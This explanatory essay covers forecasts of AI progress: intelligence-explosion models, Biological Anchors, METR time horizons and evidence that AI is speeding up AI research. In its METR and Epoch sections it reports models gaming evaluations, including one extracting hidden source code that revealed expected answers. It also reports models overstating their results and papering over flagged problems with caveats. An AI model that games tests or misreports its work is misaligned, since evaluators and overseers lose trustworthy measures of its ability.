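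Patents are as imperfect a measure of ideas as they were of effort in the studies of Moore's rule, and many inventors keep their inventions secret rather than patent them. Fort and colleagues partly answer these objections by showing that patents predict growth at least as well as they used to.

Their results weaken the claim that ideas have become scarcer across the whole economy. But American research spending still tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, and that is the basic fact that matters for a trend line. Weak markets also can't explain the figures for chips very well. Crop yields can stagnate after successful research if farmers don't buy the better seed, but the number of transistors on a chip measures what the engineers achieved, whichever company makes the sales.

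### When the results do the research

So far the number of researchers has been something that companies decide. It becomes part of the feedback if the technology itself can do research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists model this for AI. Suppose AI systems can do AI research as well as people. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the software, meaning the amount of research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and $C$ the computing power available. The amount of research labour is then $L = CA$, and the idea production function becomes

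$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\varphi+\lambda}$$

If computing power stays constant, how efficiency grows depends on whether $\varphi + \lambda$ is below, at or above 1. The table shows three cases in which efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

| $\varphi+\lambda$ | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
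| 0.8 | 22 years | 107 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 23 days |

At 0.8, better software speeds up the research, but not enough to offset its growing difficulty, and progress slows. At 1, the two effects cancel, and growth is exponential. At 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after 7.2 years. Yudkowsky's equation for simulated chip engineers, $dy/dt = e^y$, is a more extreme case, with $\varphi$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1.

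As long as $\varphi$ is below 1, the condition for explosive growth is the same as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

In other words, each doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling of the technology. Dividing the technology's past growth rate by the past growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of this ratio.

For chips the ratio was about 5.2, well above the threshold. Yudkowsky was therefore right that research effort had grown much more slowly than chips had improved. But the calculation assumes that chip progress requires only researchers' thinking, when it also requires physical experiments and new factories. For the American economy the ratio is at most about 0.4, because research effort has to grow about 5.3% a year to sustain economic growth of 2% or less.

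Estimates for software are much closer to 1. In a 2024 survey of ways to estimate idea production, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled an explosion in AI software in 2025, using a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a central value of 1.2. That value slightly favours a rapid explosion, but the data can't rule out one that fizzles out.

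These estimates may also be too high for a world in which only the software improves. AI researchers in the past had more computing power for their experiments every year, and some of the progress that seems to come from their ideas may have come from the extra experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to try to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. It largely could in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the newest models. If the second version is right, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.

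### Ord's limit on the feedback

Ord argues that the standard equation makes explosive growth look too easy because it treats the feedback as continuous. But an AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Suppose each new AI takes six months to build and its ability is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 10, ability rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and reaches 10¹⁶ after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Now suppose each AI is only one point better than the last but takes half as long to build. The generation times of six months, three months, six weeks and so on add up to one year, so ability grows without limit before the year is over.

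In Ord's model, reaching infinity in finite time requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely. Some kinds of feedback, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, take seconds but affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Each can get faster, but probably not without limit.

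Ord thinks a different sequence is plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it levels off as the software approaches some limit.

Ord's analysis makes it harder to recognise an explosion from data. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after can keep growing like that forever without reaching infinity at any date, though many people would suspect a hyperbola if a measure of AI ability grew that way. Measuring $\varphi$ and $\lambda$ over a few years can't settle whether an explosion will happen either, because that depends on whether the feedback stays strong enough at levels of ability that nobody has yet observed.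 Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

The choice of scale, which caused Bloom and colleagues so much trouble, matters less here. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress can look linear in ratings and exponential in strength. But if strength went to infinity on some date, ratings would too.

Automated research could still be fast. Even if AI gave research only a one-time tenfold speedup, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. The curve would keep its old shape, but a forecaster who extended the line from human research would be badly wrong.

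## Trend lines for AI, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, presented the first widely read trend line of the current AI boom. It showed that the computation used to train the largest AI systems, a measure of effort rather than results, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Chips have never improved that fast. Developers were buying more of them every year and running them for longer, so the trend could continue only while budgets kept multiplying, and it soon broke. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used about twice as much computation as the largest system on the graph, which dated from 2017, but continuing the trend would have required several hundred times as much.

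### Biological Anchors as a calculation

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the same quantity to forecast a date. In her 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, she estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Let $R$ be the number of arithmetic operations that training it would have taken with the methods of 2020. If better algorithms have since cut that number by a factor $a$, the largest project has a budget $b$, and one operation costs $p$, the AI becomes affordable in the first year when

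$$\frac{b}{p} \geq \frac{R}{a}$$

Cotra could extend past trends to get the budget, the price and the algorithms. In the long run she had the largest budget double every two years, the price of computing halve every two and a half years, and algorithms improve by about 30% a year. (She expected budgets to grow faster than this before 2025, and more slowly once a single project cost about 1% of a large country's output.)

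$R$ was unknown, so Cotra took several estimates of it from biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that without coming near human ability, and Cotra gave this estimate little weight. For her highest estimate, she counted the computation in every animal's nervous system over the whole of evolution, which is more than 10⁴⁰ operations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, nematode worms account for so much of this total that she could ignore all other animals. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between. These measure the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which depends on whether the network learns from feedback that arrives within seconds or only after years.

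The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

Moravec had compared the brain only with the speed of a machine. Cotra added training, budgets and algorithms, so her report is the kind of causal model that critics of trend lines ask for. But she projected each cause forward over time, so her forecast still depends on trend lines, now three instead of one.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Open Philanthropy's reply

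Yudkowsky answered in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay in the form of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as people in every area. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

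He thinks the missing number can't be derived from the brain, because a brain computes so differently from a chip. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can carry out only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise a face. It makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once. A chip performs billions of steps in sequence every second. One fast machine can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible, because many calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin. A skilled designer could therefore build a mind that needs far fewer operations than a brain, while an ignorant one might fail even with far more.

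This is a good argument that the brain's figure isn't a minimum. It doesn't show how far below that figure a designer could go, but Yudkowsky wasn't offering a date of his own.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the report more for setting rough limits than for picking a year. If brute training on the scale Cotra described would work by the 2050s, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward, so the report gives a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky's point about efficient designs fits that reading quite well. Yudkowsky also expected that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first.

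### Which number was wrong

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited the report in February 2026. By then most forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. The computation available for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each operation about three times as useful every year. Together they multiplied effective computing power by 10.7 a year.

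Cotra was fairly close on budgets and prices, but her figure for algorithms was much too low, with growth of 30% a year instead of 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow problem with a clear score. Later work found that progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that the image recognition task was an easy one with few gains left. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

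A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this mattered. It assumes that transformative AI would need 3 × 10³⁵ operations with 2020 methods, a trillion times as many as GPT-3 used, and that growth rates stay constant.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Time to grow a trillion-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.4 times | 31 years | 2051 |
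| The same, with algorithms corrected | 5.6 times | 16 years | 2036 |
| Algorithms and computation both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 years | 2032 |

Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

As with Kurzweil's curve, an error in the growth rate changes the forecast more than an error in the brain estimate does. If $R$ is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date in the last row moves by only three years. Yudkowsky's objection still has some force, because Cotra's estimates of $R$ covered more than sixteen powers of ten, a range that moves the date by about 16 years even at the fastest of these rates. Marius Hobbhahn had made the more practical criticism that she used single values for the growth rates where she needed ranges. If she had let algorithmic progress vary between 30% and 200% a year, the first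 two rows would have become one forecast of "2036 to 2051".

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one input was bad. He finds no new paradigm since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky expected, only a bend in the trend in 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that reasoning models gain ability from computation they use while answering, which Cotra's model doesn't count. GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 without the roughly hundredfold increase in training computation that had separated earlier generations. Averaging many estimates of $R$ also helps only if the estimates are relevant to the answer, and it is hard to see how nematodes are relevant.

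The corrected date of 2030 also warrants caution because nobody has built the AI in question. The date agrees with what forecasters currently believe, but it hasn't been checked against an event.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's model had no measure of what AI systems could do in the meantime. METR introduced one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

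The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From its successes and failures, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success, $P$, on a task that takes people a time $d$:

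$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (d/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less. It's also an average over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which at the time had an estimated horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task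 much sooner.

The best models of early 2025 had horizons of under two hours, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It then grew faster than that. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
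| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every four and a half months from the first row to the last. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and published doubling times for several starting dates.

| Trend measured since | Original tasks | Enlarged task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

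The doubling time gets shorter towards the present in both columns, so growth seems to have accelerated whichever tasks METR uses. But the new tasks account for part of the apparent acceleration. They raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 196-day figure in the last column also depends on old measurements, because METR didn't retest the earliest models.

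### Models that outgrew the tasks

METR needs many tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it is running out of such tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that the model's apparent jump may be a statistical artefact.

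Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon then depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
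|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first and last differ by more than four and a half doublings, which is over a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers checked runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. As of October 2026, METR had published no usable horizon for any of the newer leading models.

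In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's attempt to catch up in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues for work that a program can check, but models remain weaker on work that takes judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

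Critics had long said that METR's tasks are too tidy. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks involve no other people and few limits on resources, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, the line is too high but its slope is right. The slope is wrong only if the error grows with the length of the task, which is quite possible because the times for most of the long tasks are estimates.

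Data from real work give some reason to doubt the slope. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds from internal figures that the tasks AI can handle at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the extrapolated graph implies. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall in a small test. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

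### What the release dates stand for

METR plots models by release date, which partly reflects a business decision. Anthropic, for example, trained three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in November. If a company holds a model back for six months while time horizons double every 129 days, its point ends up about 2.7 times too low for its date. Tuomi found the same kind of ambiguity in Moore's Law, where a chip's position depended on which date one plotted.

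Between releases, companies also bought more chips, hired more researchers and found better algorithms. The graph may have encouraged this. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the graph with Moore's Law and describes AI companies trying to beat each other's horizons and spending hundreds of billions of dollars, partly in the hope of continuing the trend. Chipmakers' shared roadmap had a similar effect, though nobody has written one for AI that assigns each supplier a role.

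The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties the horizon to computing power instead of the date, because companies need computing power both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly in future, and in that case AI would reach a horizon of one month at 80% reliability about seven years later than on the trend line. The model assumes that AI can't speed up algorithmic research without more computing power, so it can't be used to test whether such a speedup would make up for a slowdown.

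*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, expects slower growth for a related reason. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and the post links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning used very little computing power at first, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Raising its share of the total from 1% to 50% gives a fiftyfold increase, on top of any growth in the total, but a company can do this only once. Moore had found a similar limit in 1975, when designers were running out of wasted space to remove from the chip.

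### A faster year at Anthropic

The growth rate of a total can rise even when each part grows at a constant rate. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

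Better evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining data on research and unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). Since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores of the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump, with no lasting change in pace.

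METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. That counts against a model in which progress always keeps pace with computing power. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

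The evidence for the 80% is mostly secret. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. Chan and Huamani's article of the same title lists METR's other caveats, which are that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The doubling is fairly well supported for tasks a computer can grade, but its cause is much less certain because readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see.

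After reading the report, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", which means two years of progress in one year.

### How much of the research AI does

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

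A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. If a share $q$ of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - q + q/12}$$

This equals 1.9 when $q$ is about 52%. Even if AI then did that share of the work instantly, research would go only 2.1 times as fast as it did originally. To go much faster, Anthropic would have to speed up the rest of the work. Chip engineers had the same difficulty with physical experiments, which faster computers didn't shorten.

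Self-reports are a poor measure, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better one. METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain compares one AI with another, on a single task where the result is easy to measure.

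AI has done much worse at research with no clear target. For "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI had two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

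*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test. Agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors rejected both attempts. The agents left more than half of their budgets unspent, so lack of resources wasn't the reason. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trials on poor data, and they never changed course after the first day. When their own AI reviewers pointed out the problems, the agents added caveats instead of fixing the problems.

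Companies can still speed up research with such systems if people choose the direction. In June, Anthropic said that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder. But that percentage counts all decisions equally, and the agents in these tests failed on a few early choices that determined everything afterwards.

AI has therefore begun to do some of the work of improving AI, as Yudkowsky expected, though people still mostly choose what to try. Whether this feedback can sustain itself depends on how much further progress each gain produces. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. On a simple reading, each gain leads to another 10 to 20% as large, and all the gains that follow add at most a quarter to the original. He wrote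 before METR's report, which found that AI was speeding up research more than many specialists had thought. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Forecasts from the same evidence

Some forecasters have extended the new, steeper line. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These extrapolations cover short periods, but they are based on about one year of faster progress and assume that the last parts of research will be no harder to automate than the first.

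Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, close to Kurzweil's old date of 2029 for human-level AI. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. This argument by analogy is fairly strong, since AI went from solving school problems to proving famous conjectures in a few years. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

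Ege Erdil, whose estimates of research feedback for the chess program Stockfish were slightly below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two therefore disagree less than one would think from the dates 2030 and 2040.

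Forecasters should learn more about who is right over the next few years by watching the tasks that take judgement, since both would expect rapid progress on checkable tasks. It would be evidence for Patel's date if METR's staff started to find AI-designed tests useful, or if agents started to answer open research questions to the satisfaction of the people who posed them.
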